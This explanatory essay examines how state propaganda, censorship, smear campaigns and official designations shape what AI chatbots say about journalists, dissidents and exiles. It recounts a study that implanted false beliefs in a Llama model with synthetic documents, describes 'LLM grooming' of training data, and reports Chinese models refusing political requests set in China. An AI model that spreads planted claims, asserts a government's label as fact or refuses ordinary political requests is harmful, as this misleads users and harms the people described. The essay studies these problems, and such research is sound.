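# How governments shape what AI models say about their critics

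## How a chatbot comes to say something about a person

A chatbot is a conversational interface to a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. When someone asks a chatbot who a certain journalist is, the answer depends on what other people have written about that journalist, on what the developer has trained the model to say or avoid, and often on pages the system looks up before answering. Governments can influence all three. They put people on terrorist lists and registers of foreign agents, run or pay for news outlets, block the outlets they dislike, and in some countries regulate the companies that build the models.

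The targets are people a government has some reason to discredit: journalists, activists, exiles who continue their opposition from abroad, and officials of foreign states. Much of the evidence comes from autocracies, but democracies appear in it too. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counted state media pages in a large collection of web text. The United States had the most in English, with 15.7 million, followed by Russia with 8.26 million, then Australia and Britain. The count includes any outlet that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, so it covers the editorially independent BBC as well as Russia's RT, and a high page count doesn't prove propaganda. An outlet's classification can also change. State Media Monitor, the database used for the labels, classed the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, as independent until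 2025 and now classes it as controlled, which moved 58.3% of the American pages into the controlled category.

### From web page to answer

Text about a person first reaches a model in pretraining, the earliest and largest stage of its training. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of copied web pages. FineWeb, an open training dataset, consists of Common Crawl pages that have been filtered for quality and cleared of duplicates, and it contains more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in English alone. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of such text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. What the finished model can say about a journalist depends on how often the name appeared in the text and what was written around it, because the model contains no file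 on anyone.

A page can enter the training data only if it is online, open to crawlers and good enough to pass the filters, and these conditions favour some publishers over others. Many news organisations now block crawlers. Li and colleagues found that from late 2024 the pages of editorially independent state media fell several-fold in the English crawls, while those of controlled outlets changed far less. They attributed the drop to publishers opting out. All state media still made up only 0.19% of the English pages in 2025, so the imbalance probably has little effect on subjects with plenty of coverage.

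The next stage is post-training, in which the developer trains the model further to follow instructions and keep to the company's rules. In the most common method, people compare answers and the model learns to produce the sort they prefer. Developers can also add guardrails, which are separate programs that check the question or the answer and step in when either breaks a rule. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) uses the form of a refusal to guess its origin. An error message, or one stock sentence that comes back for many different questions, suggests a guardrail, while a refusal worded differently each time suggests the model's training. The location of the restriction matters a good deal for people outside the developer's country. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) observes that a filter on a company's servers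 affects only that company's service, whereas a restriction in the weights is present in every copy that anyone downloads.

Many chatbots also use retrieval. The system searches the web or a document store and adds the passages it finds to the model's input alongside the question, and the model writes its answer from them. Retrieval can fill gaps left by pretraining, and a publisher can affect an answer without waiting for the next training run. In an experiment on 251 disputed territories, Li and colleagues had four models draw on state media, and a country's own outlets moved the answers toward that country's claims. The models date from 2024 and the experiment was about land, not people, but retrieval works the same way for both.

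### What it means for a model to believe something

Saying that a chatbot "believes" a reporter took bribes is convenient, and it need not imply an inner life if behaviour alone decides whether the word applies. In this sense, a model believes what it asserts consistently across wordings, languages and challenges. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls this "belief*" in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, using the asterisk to set aside the question of consciousness, and gives five conditions for it. In the reporter's case, they require the model to say she took bribes when asked directly, to mention it where relevant (in a summary of her career, for example), to rarely deny it or claim not to know, to draw the obvious consequences, and to keep doing all this fairly consistently until new evidence arrives.

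Schwitzgebel thought that the models of early 2025 did not generally qualify. Asked which element stands two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and in one answer gave both iron and cobalt. Later evidence is kinder to the idea. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 different questions and decisions about the same case to a range of models, with 500 cases in each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. For each case they inferred a single number z between 0 and 1, the degree of belief, and tried to predict from it the answers they had held back. For a yes-or-no decision their model is

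logit Pr(yes) = a + b · logit(z),

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and a and b are constants fitted to each question. The probability of a yes can therefore only rise, or only fall, as the belief grows stronger. With the most capable models the predictions put held-back answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time; with weaker models they did much worse. None of the three fields involves the biography of a real person, and one would expect less coherence where a model has seen little text.

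A model's belief can also be shallow or deep. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model on one false claim at a time, using 40,000 artificial documents mixed with ordinary web text. They then tested whether the model applied the claim in related tasks and kept to it when challenged. Plausible falsehoods, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV league in 2022, held up well. The claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law held up much less well. When the researchers only stated a falsehood in the model's instructions, the model used it but often gave it up when challenged.

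The experiment suggests two things about government critics, though it tested neither. A false charge against a little-known reporter may persist once it is in the training text, because, like the golf story and unlike the gravity one, it contradicts almost nothing else the model has learned. A charge that comes only from a retrieved page is more like an instruction, and may disappear from the model's answers once the page is gone.

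### Four ways an answer can go wrong

Suppose a court convicts a provincial reporter of extremism after she writes about a minister's property. A chatbot can misdescribe her by asserting something false, such as that she worked for a foreign intelligence service. It can call her an extremist rather than say, accurately, that the government lists her as one, which presents the government's verdict as fact. It can get every fact right but slant the tone by putting the conviction first and the word "journalist" in inverted commas. It can also omit facts, such as the minister's property, her articles or her appeal.

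False assertions are the easiest to catch, and most tests look for them. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes a case in which Russian state media reported that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in a strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. The Danish military denied that any such instructor existed, but several chatbots, including Meta's, repeated the story as fact. Sadeghi is an editor at NewsGuard, which audits chatbots and sells their developers a product for countering false claims, so its choice of examples should be treated with some care. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports better results from a more recent test, which NPR ran with NewsGuard on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results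 did worse.

Such tests would miss much of what could happen to the convicted reporter. A label can pass a fact-check because the listing behind it is real. A slant in tone shows only when answers are compared. For example, Yang (2024) notes in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that when ChatGPT was asked why Mao Zedong was a great leader, it offered more praise in Chinese than in English.

Omissions are even harder to detect, because someone has to decide what a complete answer would contain. Noels and colleagues distinguish "hard censorship", where a model refuses to answer, from "soft censorship", where it leaves out something important without saying so. They use both terms without presuming intent. To detect soft censorship, they compare models and count a fact as omitted if one model leaves it out but enough others mention it. Such a fact might be a person's part in a war crime or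 in an advance in human rights. The method works for famous people, but it can't detect an omission when nearly every model lacks the fact, which may usually be the case for an obscure dissident.

### Why obscure people are easier to misdescribe

A model is more accurate about a fact when more of its training documents cover it. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge (2022)* counted the documents that mention the people, places and things in both a question and its answer, and found that the relationship with accuracy was causal as well as correlational. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the study estimated that they would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions with little support in the training text. Letting models retrieve relevant documents reduced the dependence on document count. One planted article does little to change what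 a model says about a president, who is covered in millions of pages, hostile and friendly, in dozens of languages. It could matter more for a local journalist, who may be covered in only a few dozen pages, some of them possibly from the prosecutor.

Search engines had this problem before chatbots did. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in May 2018. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) uses it for search terms on which the relevant material is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Its mildest example is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas settlement of roughly 500 people about which the web had little except automatically generated pages. Anyone could have put a new website on the first page of results with some basic search optimisation.

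They also describe voids that open suddenly around the names of places and suspects after violent news. When a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs in November 2017, manipulators on Twitter and Reddit tied the town and then the gunman's name to "Antifa", and within hours the association had reached the search results and a *Newsweek* headline. An arrest can open a similar void around a dissident's name, because people start searching for it when most of the available text comes from the authorities. Retrieval is then of limited help because it finds the same few pages.

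A government has more influence over the text available in a language when most of its speakers live under that government. By Yang's figures, more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China and eight in ten Russian speakers live in Russia, so most text in either language comes from people under a single government, which deletes some of what they write and frightens others out of writing. China blocks Wikipedia, whose Chinese edition had 1.3 million entries when Yang wrote; the government-backed Baidu Baike had over 27 million. *TildeOpen LLM (2026)*, which describes a model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training text, argues that Russian web text on LGBT subjects leans toward the state's position, whatever Russians may think, because restrictions on "LGBT propaganda" in effect criminalise dissent. In smaller languages, a few outlets can supply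 a large share of the text. Li and colleagues found that state media from all countries together supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in their data.

NewsGuard's audits fit this pattern. Sadeghi reports that every leading chatbot except DeepSeek correctly described the massacre at Bucha, which media across the world had covered, and that the failures were concentrated in obscure stories and in languages with little reliable news. Extending this from obscure stories to obscure people is still an inference. Noels and colleagues studied 2,371 political figures who all have Wikipedia articles in six languages, which excludes most of the people at greatest risk. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) find the same weakness across the field, where the usual evaluations obscure how models behave on rare knowledge.

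### Three kinds of state influence

Some governments or their contractors publish text for models to absorb or cite, a practice known as LLM grooming. Far more state-backed text is meant for people but reaches models anyway. The Russian operation Storm-1516 spread stories that Volodymyr Zelenskyy had bought villas and a superyacht with stolen Western aid. Members of the US Congress repeated such corruption stories, and Sadeghi found that several chatbots did too, using Russian propaganda sites as sources. Ordinary state news reaches models in the same way, and *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces its effect on them through the training data. Censorship also affects models by removing text they would otherwise have learned from. Noels and colleagues cite earlier research in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when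 asked in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, but not in Traditional Chinese.

A single article can serve both human readers and AI models, and the text seldom shows which audience the publisher had in mind. The difference hardly matters to the person described, but it matters to an AI developer. A developer can block an entire network built to feed models, but blocking a national news agency would also remove useful information such as weather reports and election results.

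Governments can also impose rules on developers, and China has gone furthest. It requires providers of generative AI to register before launch and to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, by the think tank CEIAS, counts 611 registered services by November 2025. Pan and Xu compared models on 145 political questions in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. According to CEIAS's summary of the study, the Chinese models refused between 30 and 60% of the time, and the Western ones at most 3%.

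A high refusal rate might reflect general caution, so Liu and colleagues kept the request the same and changed only the country. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse help with a political activity set in China than with the same activity in a foreign or invented place. They refused requests to organise people more often than requests for criticism, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese censors, who tolerate much criticism but suppress what might bring a crowd together. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the pattern does not prove that the regulations caused the refusals, because models from different countries also differ in their training data and their developers' other choices. The requests also concerned political activities rather than descriptions of people, and a model that refuses to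 help organise a march may still describe the person who organised one.

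## Earlier cases: search results, Wikipedia and risk databases

Before chatbots, people looked up journalists and exiles on search engines or Wikipedia, and banks checked customers against commercial databases of risky people and companies. Governments and their contractors tried to get hostile text into all three. Investigators have documented several attempts in detail, though they could not always establish who paid or whether the target was harmed.

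### Chinese state media in search results

Adrian Zenz, an anthropologist based in the United States, studies Xinjiang, the region of western China where the government has interned Uyghurs on a mass scale. Chinese state outlets often attack him. *Winning the Web* (Brandt, Schafer and colleagues, 2022), a study for two Washington research groups, Brookings and the Alliance for Securing Democracy, used his name as one of 12 search terms. Six of the other terms also concerned Xinjiang, and five concerned the origins of Covid-19. Every day for 120 days, from November 2021 to February 2022, the researchers collected the first page of results for each term from Google Search, Google News, Bing Search, Bing News and YouTube. They checked whether each result came directly from an outlet or organisation backed by the Chinese government.

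About 16% of the 70,042 results came from state media. The share was 25% on both Google News and YouTube and 18% on Bing News, but only 8% on Google Search and 5% on Bing Search. These averages understate how often state media appeared in searches for Zenz. They were among the top results for his name on at least 118 of the 120 days, in news, web and video searches alike, but appeared in the news results for the word "Uyghur" on only 10 days. The researchers classified results by publisher, not content, so the numbers measure how often a searcher would have seen outlets that malign Zenz, and some of the pages may have been mild. The study also did not measure how many people clicked on the results or how much they harmed him.

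The Chinese state funds the outlets, so they can publish on a subject every day without a paywall, even when there is no news. This may have helped them rank highly, because search engines favour fresh pages. "Western media and think tanks aren't producing content every day about Xinjiang," Bret Schafer, one of the study's lead authors, told the *Wall Street Journal* in an interview excerpted in the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *China excels in Google rankings on Xinjiang and Covid-19 searches*. Brandt and colleagues could not tell whether the outlets were targeting particular search terms or just benefited from publishing so much.

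State media supplied more than a fifth of the results for the Xinjiang terms but only 7.6% for the Covid terms. Brandt and colleagues suggest the Covid figure may be lower because the pandemic had drawn abundant reliable coverage and because the search companies had worked hard to limit health misinformation. Searches for an individual scholar's name are unlikely to have either protection.

These figures leave out state articles that reached readers through other publishers. The researchers matched headlines exactly and found 19 outlets in 16 countries that had republished Chinese state articles. Including them would raise the total by nearly 10%. One was the *Helsinki Times*, an English-language Finnish outlet with a section for articles from *China Daily*. Its piece about foreign diplomats who "debunk lies" about Xinjiang appeared in web results for "Xinjiang debunked" almost every day.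 A reader who would discount *China Daily* might well trust the same article in a Finnish newspaper. On YouTube, including 16 influencer accounts with ties to Beijing would have raised the state media count by 27%.

### A smear campaign for hire

Much more is known about the harm done to Hazim Nada, because anonymous hackers gave him documents from the firm that targeted him. Nada, an American-born oil trader, founded Lord Energy in 2008 and did well exporting Algerian oil to Asia. His father was once a prominent figure in the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that the United Arab Emirates treats as an enemy. Nada says he has never been associated with the Brotherhood.

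The firm was Alp Services, a private intelligence company that Mario Brero founded in Geneva in 1989. According to Mediapart, a French news site that obtained many of the firm's files, the Emirati secret services directly oversaw Alp's work in France, where a court had earlier convicted Brero of illegally procuring summaries of a man's telephone calls. Bridge Initiative's *Alp Services* (2024), a Georgetown University factsheet compiled from press investigations, reports that Brero took fourteen pages of talking points to Abu Dhabi in August 2017 and proposed making targets "appear as perverts, corrupts or extremists" to the press, the public and officials. It also reports that the Emirates paid at least €5.7 million over the next three years for a campaign in which Nada was one of the targets.

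Bloomberg's *Oil Trader Sues UAE Claiming Smear Campaign Bankrupted His Firm* describes the operation against Nada as his lawyers presented it in court. Alp's action plan of February 2018 called for a "network of trusted journalists and editors", negative Wikipedia pages, and warnings to banks and compliance databases. Over that year, according to the lawsuit, Alp commissioned articles and blog posts that falsely described Lord Energy as a front for financing terrorism. It also edited Wikipedia and sent tips under false names to World-Check, a compliance database that Lord Energy's banks used. The banks stopped working with the company, and it declared bankruptcy in April 2019.

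Wikipedia keeps a public history of every edit, so outsiders could check part of this account. HaeB and Kolbe (2023), in *Tentacles of Emirates plot attempt to ensnare Wikipedia*, an article for the encyclopedia's volunteer newspaper, matched press reports of the leaked emails to specific edits. An account that edited on no other subject created a French article on Lord Energy in June 2018. Another such account added what appears to be the planted material to the article on Credit Suisse in July 2019, and it stayed there until January 2021. If this is the right edit, it came three months after the bankruptcy and can't have contributed to it, but readers of the bank's article could have seen the allegation for a year and a half.

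They also traced edits about Kamel Jendoubi, a French-Tunisian human rights advocate who had chaired a United Nations panel on the war in Yemen. The panel reported in 2018 that the Emirates might have committed war crimes there. In January 2019 a single-purpose account added a "controversies" section to his French article, and a second one expanded it that August. Editors deleted most of it in the spring of 2021. When an anonymous user tried to remove similar material from the English article around then, another editor restored it, calling the removal "likely censorship". A more limited deletion, with a fuller explanation, succeeded only in July 2022. Editors are generally right to suspect people who quietly delete criticism from Wikipedia, since they are often trying to hide something, but in this case that suspicion harmed Jendoubi.

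Nada sued in Washington in January 2024, asking for $2.77 billion. OffshoreAlert's *Hazim Nada et al v. United Arab Emirates et al* (2024) summarises his original complaint, which named the Emirati president and the state oil company among the defendants. The amended complaint it lists for August 2024 named neither but kept the state as a defendant. These are one party's allegations, and Nada stands to gain a great deal of money by showing that the smear, rather than the ordinary risks of commodity trading, ruined his firm. But the sequence from contract to planted text to closed accounts is unusually complete, and much of it comes from the contractor's own papers.

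Most of the others on Alp's lists lacked the company, lawyers and, eventually, hacked files that helped Nada find out what the firm was doing. Alp gave Emirati intelligence the names of more than 1,000 people and 400 organisations in 18 European countries, as supposed members of a Muslim Brotherhood network. Bridge Initiative says the description was often wrong, and that the French names included ministers, mayors and the national research centre CNRS. To spread its material, Alp invented a blogger, "Tanya Klein", who published fifteen posts against the Brotherhood and Qatar in Mediapart's section for readers between 2018 and 2021. The magazine *Valeurs Actuelles* also quoted her. Alp also targeted the German branch of the charity Islamic Relief, which had received millions of euros in funding. Bridge Initiative blames the pressure Alp created for the end of that support in 2020. A headline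 on the page for European Investigative Collaborations' *Abu Dhabi Secrets*, the joint press investigation of the leak, reports that France and Switzerland are investigating Alp.

### World-Check and the cost of a listing

Alp's plan included World-Check, a database that banks consult, because a bank can do more harm to someone than a member of the public can. World-Check compiles profiles of people and organisations from sanctions lists, official statements, court records and news reports, and sorts them into categories such as terrorism or financial crime. A bank that finds a customer in the terrorism category can close the account without proving anything or telling the customer why. It isn't clear whether World-Check ever acted on the tips about Nada, and the lawsuit, as Bloomberg describes it, attributes the banks' withdrawal to the articles.

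The best-known correction concerns Finsbury Park Mosque in London, which World-Check had placed in its terrorism category even though new trustees had taken over in 2005 and broken with the mosque's extremist past. HSBC closed the mosque's account in 2014. Thomson Reuters, which then owned the database, apologised in court in 2017 and paid £10,000 in damages. No government is known to have planted the entry, but the case shows that an old reputation can remain in a compiled profile after the facts have changed. A government that controls both official statements and the news can also distort profiles compiled from them. If prosecutors accuse a critic of extremism and state newspapers then call him an extremist, the two may look like independent sources even though both come from the government.

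### Fake local newspapers

Contractors who plant articles can also build the outlets that publish them. In October 2023 the Italian newspaper *Il Foglio* exposed six websites that posed as Italian news outlets, such as Roma Journal and Napoli Money. *PAPERWALL* (2024), by the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, used the sites' shared internet addresses and common design to link them to a network of at least 123 domains that imitated local news outlets in 30 countries. Most of the content was harmless. The sites copied articles from real local newspapers, apparently by machine, and mixed them with commercial press releases, many about cryptocurrency. A smaller part consisted of Chinese state media articles, conspiracy theories about the United States and personal attacks on people whom Beijing regards as hostile.

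One target was Li-Meng Yan, a Chinese virologist who alleges that the Covid-19 virus came from a Chinese government laboratory. Scientists have widely dismissed her theory, but the anonymous articles attacked her character and professional reputation, without evidence. In October 2023 the sites carried a campaign against her supposed appointment to a post at the University of Pennsylvania's medical school. In December every active site in the network ran an article calling her "a complete rumor maker". Similar articles appeared on blogging platforms and on websites outside the network, so the sites were probably repeating a campaign that began elsewhere.

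Much of the material came from Times Newswire, an anonymous press release service that 98 of the 123 domains linked to. It filed political attacks under "press releases", among thousands of real ones, and later deleted some of the attacks. The Citizen Lab found the headlines of two deleted articles attacking Li Hongzhi, the founder of the religious movement Falun Gong. Deleting articles makes it harder for investigators to connect the sites or measure a campaign, but the claims still circulate if others have already repeated them.

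South Korea's cyber security agency had attributed the Korean sites to Haimai, a public relations firm in Shenzhen, mainly because Haimai advertised paid placements on them. That was weak evidence because at least three other companies were selling placements on the same network. The Citizen Lab found stronger evidence that the two oldest domains used the same Google advertising account as Haimai's own website. This ties Haimai to the network but does not identify the client who ordered the attacks on Yan. The Citizen Lab treats the network as an example of the Chinese government's use of private firms. That is plausible given the content, but the Citizen Lab produced no contract or payment like those in the Alp files. According to Newslaundry's *123 Chinese websites ‘posing as local news outlets’ in 30 countries* (2024), the Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that it was a double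 standard to call pro-China reports disinformation and anti-China ones true.

Hardly anyone read the sites. Most did not register in the traffic-measuring service the Citizen Lab used, and some of the more general English-language ones drew about 50 visitors a day. The researchers found no sign that established media had picked up any of the stories, and judged the effect so far negligible. They warned that people targeted by such attacks can lose their jobs or be harassed, but they did not document either in Yan's case.

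Investigators have since found similar networks. *Networks of Inauthentic News Sites* (2024), from the Singapore research school RSIS, describes four sites that pose as Singaporean news outlets and appear to belong to a distributor with a strategic relationship to Times Newswire. *Glass Onion*, from Graphika, which investigates influence operations, covers a network run by Chinese firms that have contracts with bodies linked to the Communist Party. Graphika could not determine whether those bodies knew that the websites were deceptive, even though it knew about the contracts. A search engine or chatbot with access only to the pages has little chance of determining this.

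### Who controls Wikipedia

Alp used throwaway accounts to change individual articles. A group that gains administrator rights can do more, because administrators can block other users and protect disputed pages from changes. In September 2021, after investigating for nearly a year, the Wikimedia Foundation, the American non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, banned seven users in mainland China and removed the administrator powers of 12 more. Engadget's *Wikipedia banned seven users after reported 'infiltration' by a Chinese group* reports that the Foundation feared "capture", in which a group takes control of editing to favour one viewpoint, and that it acted after credible threats to volunteers' safety.

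The dispute centred on a group called Wikimedians of Mainland China. The Record's *Wikimedia bans seven Chinese users citing security risk* reports that the group was founded in 2017 and claimed more than 280 members, in a country that had blocked Wikipedia since 2019. Maggie Dennis, the Foundation's vice president for community resilience, said that editors had tried to manipulate articles and administrator elections, and that some users had been physically harmed. ThePrint's *Wikipedia bans Chinese editors, pro-Beijing editors call it ‘well-calculated suppression’* reports that the group called the grounds for the bans baseless in an open letter, and that pro-Beijing editors described the action as "well-calculated suppression".

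The Next Web's *Why Wikimedia banned seven Chinese based editors for ‘infiltration’* (2021) quotes Dennis as saying that some members promoted "the aims of China, as interpreted through whatever filters they may bring". That description would cover patriotic volunteers as well as agents. Many headlines implied that the Chinese state had infiltrated Wikipedia, but Dennis had not said so, and Wikipedia's own article on the affair records that she did not intend to accuse the Chinese government. The Foundation has good reason to withhold evidence that might identify the editors who complained, but without it outsiders can't judge how far the manipulation went, or whether it affected the biographies of critics.

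A similar dispute arose in the Middle East after the Foundation banned 16 users in the region in December 2022 for editing with conflicts of interest. Two advocacy groups, DAWN and SMEX, then said that the Saudi government had infiltrated Wikipedia by recruiting its senior editors in the country, and had imprisoned two administrators. The Foundation disputed this account, saying that the bans were unrelated to the arrests and covered editors across the region. The imprisonments may matter as much as any recruitment, because a volunteer who could go to prison for an edit will probably avoid editing a dissident's article.

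Russia has instead encouraged a rival to Wikipedia. In 2023 Vladimir Medeyko, who had long led Wikipedia's volunteers in the country, copied Wikipedia's 1.9 million Russian articles into a new encyclopedia called Ruwiki. HaeB and Kolbe cite a *Telegraph* report that Ruwiki's article on Ukraine did not mention the Russian invasion, and that Ruwiki had left out the articles on the mutiny led by Yevgeny Prigozhin, head of the Wagner mercenary group. Most of the text is still Wikipedia's, and the omissions are hard to notice without comparing the two.

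### From a list of sources to a single answer

A page of search results lists each source separately. Someone who searched for Adrian Zenz in 2021 could see that one link led to the state outlet *Global Times* and another to an independent newspaper, and could ignore either. A chatbot that retrieves the same ten pages combines them into one answer. It may leave out the state outlet's accusation or attribute it to the outlet, which makes the reader better off than with the search results. It may also repeat the accusation without saying who made it. Links at the end of the answer help only readers who open them and work out which claim came from which page.

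Wikipedia and World-Check had already merged sources in this way, and World-Check is the closer parallel. Wikipedia's edit history let HaeB and Kolbe date the insertions and see which accounts had made them. A bank clerk looking at a World-Check risk category has much less information about where it came from. So does a chatbot user when the answer comes from the model's weights, which contain no record of sources. Deleting a paragraph about Jendoubi from Wikipedia corrects the article for later readers but doesn't change a model already trained on it.

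PAPERWALL's weakness was that it had almost no readers, but this matters less when text is collected to train AI models. A crawler can copy a page that nobody visits, and if it does so before the operators delete an attack, the text may outlast the page. But if a developer removes duplicates from the training data, identical articles on a hundred fake newspapers could have little more effect than one, unless the operators reword each copy, which language models have made easy.

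## Official designations: terrorist lists, foreign-agent registers and wanted notices

A government can get a charge against a critic repeated by making it official, without hiring a contractor or building fake newspapers. An official designation is a legal or administrative label that a state puts on a person or group, such as terrorist, extremist, foreign agent or wanted. A ministry or police force publishes the designation, news agencies report it, and local media and compliance databases such as World-Check repeat it. Most of them do so in good faith, since a designation is news. Web crawlers then copy the ministry's page and the reports about it.

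Some governments designate people without involving a court. In March 2021 China's foreign ministry imposed sanctions on Adrian Zenz and several European legislators, accusing them of spreading lies about Xinjiang. In October 2024 the Israeli army named six Al Jazeera journalists in Gaza as members of militant groups, which the network denied.

### Russia's compulsory label

Russian media have to repeat one such label, "foreign agent". The Justice Ministry keeps a public register, and The Moscow Times' *Putin signs law making it easier to prosecute foreign agents* (2025) puts the number of people, organisations and outlets designated since 2012 at nearly 1,000, including the newspaper itself. The term suggests foreign funding, but since 2022 the authorities have been able to list anyone they consider "under foreign influence". Meduza's *Russia's State Duma tightens rules for foreign agents*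 (2026) cites a count of 178 people and 37 organisations added in 2025. According to a deputy justice minister, the authorities had found foreign funding in only 4% of that year's cases.

Article 4 of the media law bans outlets from publishing any information about a listed person without mentioning the listing. The Supreme Court of Russia's *Дело № АКПИ24-967* (2025), the ruling that closed the news site MR7.ru, concerned three articles from 2024. One featured a lawyer talking about domestic violence and mentioned the politician Maxim Reznik. Another reported a murder investigation in Chechnya and mentioned the rights group SK SOS. The third was about election officials in St Petersburg who had dismissed a video of possible ballot-stuffing as fake. It mentioned the politician Boris Vishnevsky, whom the ministry had put on the register 17 days earlier.

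The site had corrected the articles after official warnings, and its owner said it had paid the fines. On appeal the owner argued that the articles were not about anything the listed people had done as foreign agents. The Supreme Court of Russia rejected this argument in *Дело № АПЛ25-63* (2025), because an outlet must add the label whenever it mentions a listed person, whatever the article is about.

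The rule could greatly affect what language models learn about the people on the register. Any article about Vishnevsky that a Russian outlet lawfully publishes now contains the words "foreign agent", whatever its subject. So does his own writing if he obeys the law, because listed people must attach a prominent disclaimer to their publications and social media posts. The rule also covers academic work. OmGPU's *О необходимости маркировки иноагентов в статьях* (2026), guidance from a university library in Omsk, instructs authors to add the label when they cite a foreign agent in scholarly and teaching texts. A developer's quality filters would probably keep such texts.

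The penalties have grown over time. *New fines for media and "false journalists"* (Richter, 2021) describes an April 2021 law that introduced fines for media that carried material from "foreign agent" outlets without the label. A June 2025 law raised the fine for unlabelled content by foreign agents from 30,000 to 50,000 roubles (about €500) and allowed courts to try them in their absence for offences committed abroad, according to *Foreign agents*, a page by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). Older coverage is less affected. Articles about Vishnevsky from before March 2024 lack the label unless an editor added it later.

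The label is less certain to reach a model's answers. When developers remove duplicate text from training data, they may also remove a standard sentence that recurs on thousands of pages. Editors who fear the fate of MR7.ru may leave listed people out of their articles, and a model would then learn less about those people rather than something hostile.

The register seems to have had little effect at first on GigaChat, the chatbot of the state-owned bank Sberbank. In August 2025 a pro-war blogger asked it for objective Russian-language media, and it recommended several outlets on the register. Meduza's *‘Commitment to providing facts without bias’* (2025) takes its title from GigaChat's description of Meduza. Journalists at The Bell, another news site, got similar answers, but a day after they published them, the chatbot recommended the state agencies TASS and RIA Novosti instead. Meduza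 believes the developers stepped in. If so, they changed the recommendations within a day, though years of compulsory labelling had not stopped the chatbot from recommending listed outlets. The evidence comes from a handful of conversations about what to read, not about anyone's biography.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the system in *Kobaliya and Others v. Russia* in October 2024, three months before MR7.ru closed. It found that the criteria for listing people were vague, that the authorities applied them arbitrarily, and that the compulsory label stigmatised those who carried it. Russian law requires outlets to mention the listing but not the judgment, so most Russian pages that contain the label probably don't mention the ruling.

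### Wanted notices in Hong Kong

When no law sets the wording, publishers choose their own, and some leave out the qualifiers. On 25 July 2025 the Hong Kong police offered rewards for information about 19 people abroad whom they suspected of organising or joining a "Hong Kong Parliament" in exile. They offered HK$1 million (about US$127,000) each for four of them and HK$200,000 each for the other 15, according to the Hong Kong government's announcement, *Persons wanted for suspected contravention of Hong Kong National Security Law*. The 19 include Feng Chongyi, an Australian academic, and Sasha Gong, a US citizen. JURIST's *Hong Kong escalates pressure on overseas activists with passport cancellations, financial bans* (2025) reports objections from the United States, Britain and the European Union. The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, condemned the notices as an attempt to "silence or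 intimidate Americans".

The police announcement first describes 19 people as "suspected" of offences, but later calls them "fugitives" and states without qualification that their organisation "aims to subvert state power". Shi (2025) mixes allegation and assertion in the same way in *HK police issue warrants, bounties for 19 subversive group members*, a report for the state newspaper *China Daily*. Her first sentence says the 19 are accused of "allegedly" organising or joining the group, but the headline calls them members of a subversive group. The report is time-stamped 28 minutes before the police announcement, so the headline can't have come from the announcement.

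*HK police issue wanted notices for 19 individuals linked to subversive organization* (Chen, 2025), published in another state newspaper, *Global Times*, calls the group subversive without saying who judged it so. GlobalSecurity.org, an American military reference site, hosts a copy of the article, so a developer who filtered out Chinese state media by web address would miss that copy.

On 4 August the Hong Kong government issued a further statement about 16 of the 19, again writing that they were "suspected of committing offences". The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) repeated much of the statement almost word for word, including the phrase "the aforementioned fugitives". It also stated as fact that all of them had "persistently engaged in acts and activities endangering national security".

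Leung (2025), in *Hong Kong police offer bounties to help catch overseas pro-democracy activists*, a report carried by the *Independent*, refers instead to the activists' roles in "what they called a subversive organisation". The phrase "what they called" attributes the judgement to the police. A chatbot summarising all these pages together could easily omit that attribution.

### Reporting a label and asserting it

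The loss matters more when someone with authority has since rejected the accusation. Dolkun Isa fled China in the 1990s and later led the World Uyghur Congress, an exile organisation based in Munich. Germany gave him refugee status in 1996 and later citizenship. According to Human Rights Watch (2017), which wrote to the international police organisation Interpol about his case, German police told him in 1999 that there was a red notice for him.

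A red notice is a request to police forces worldwide to find a person and arrest them provisionally, pending extradition or similar proceedings. It is not an international arrest warrant, as EJIL: Talk!'s *The Channel INTERPOL Has Chosen Not to Watch* (2026) points out. In 2016 a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry said that Interpol wanted the Uyghur dissident Dolkun Isa for "violent terrorist activities including bombing, robbery and murder". Isa denied this but could not challenge the notice properly, because China refused to let Interpol confirm to him that it existed. Interpol had deleted the notice by February 2018, according to *INTERPOL deletes Red Notice against persecuted Uyghur dissident Dolkun Isa* by Fair Trials, a London rights group that had been filing requests on his behalf since 2010.

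A chatbot could describe him in either of these ways:

- Dolkun Isa is a Uyghur terrorist.
- In 2016 China's foreign ministry said that Dolkun Isa was wanted through Interpol for terrorist violence, which he denies. Germany had given him refugee status in 1996, and Interpol deleted the notice against him by February 2018.

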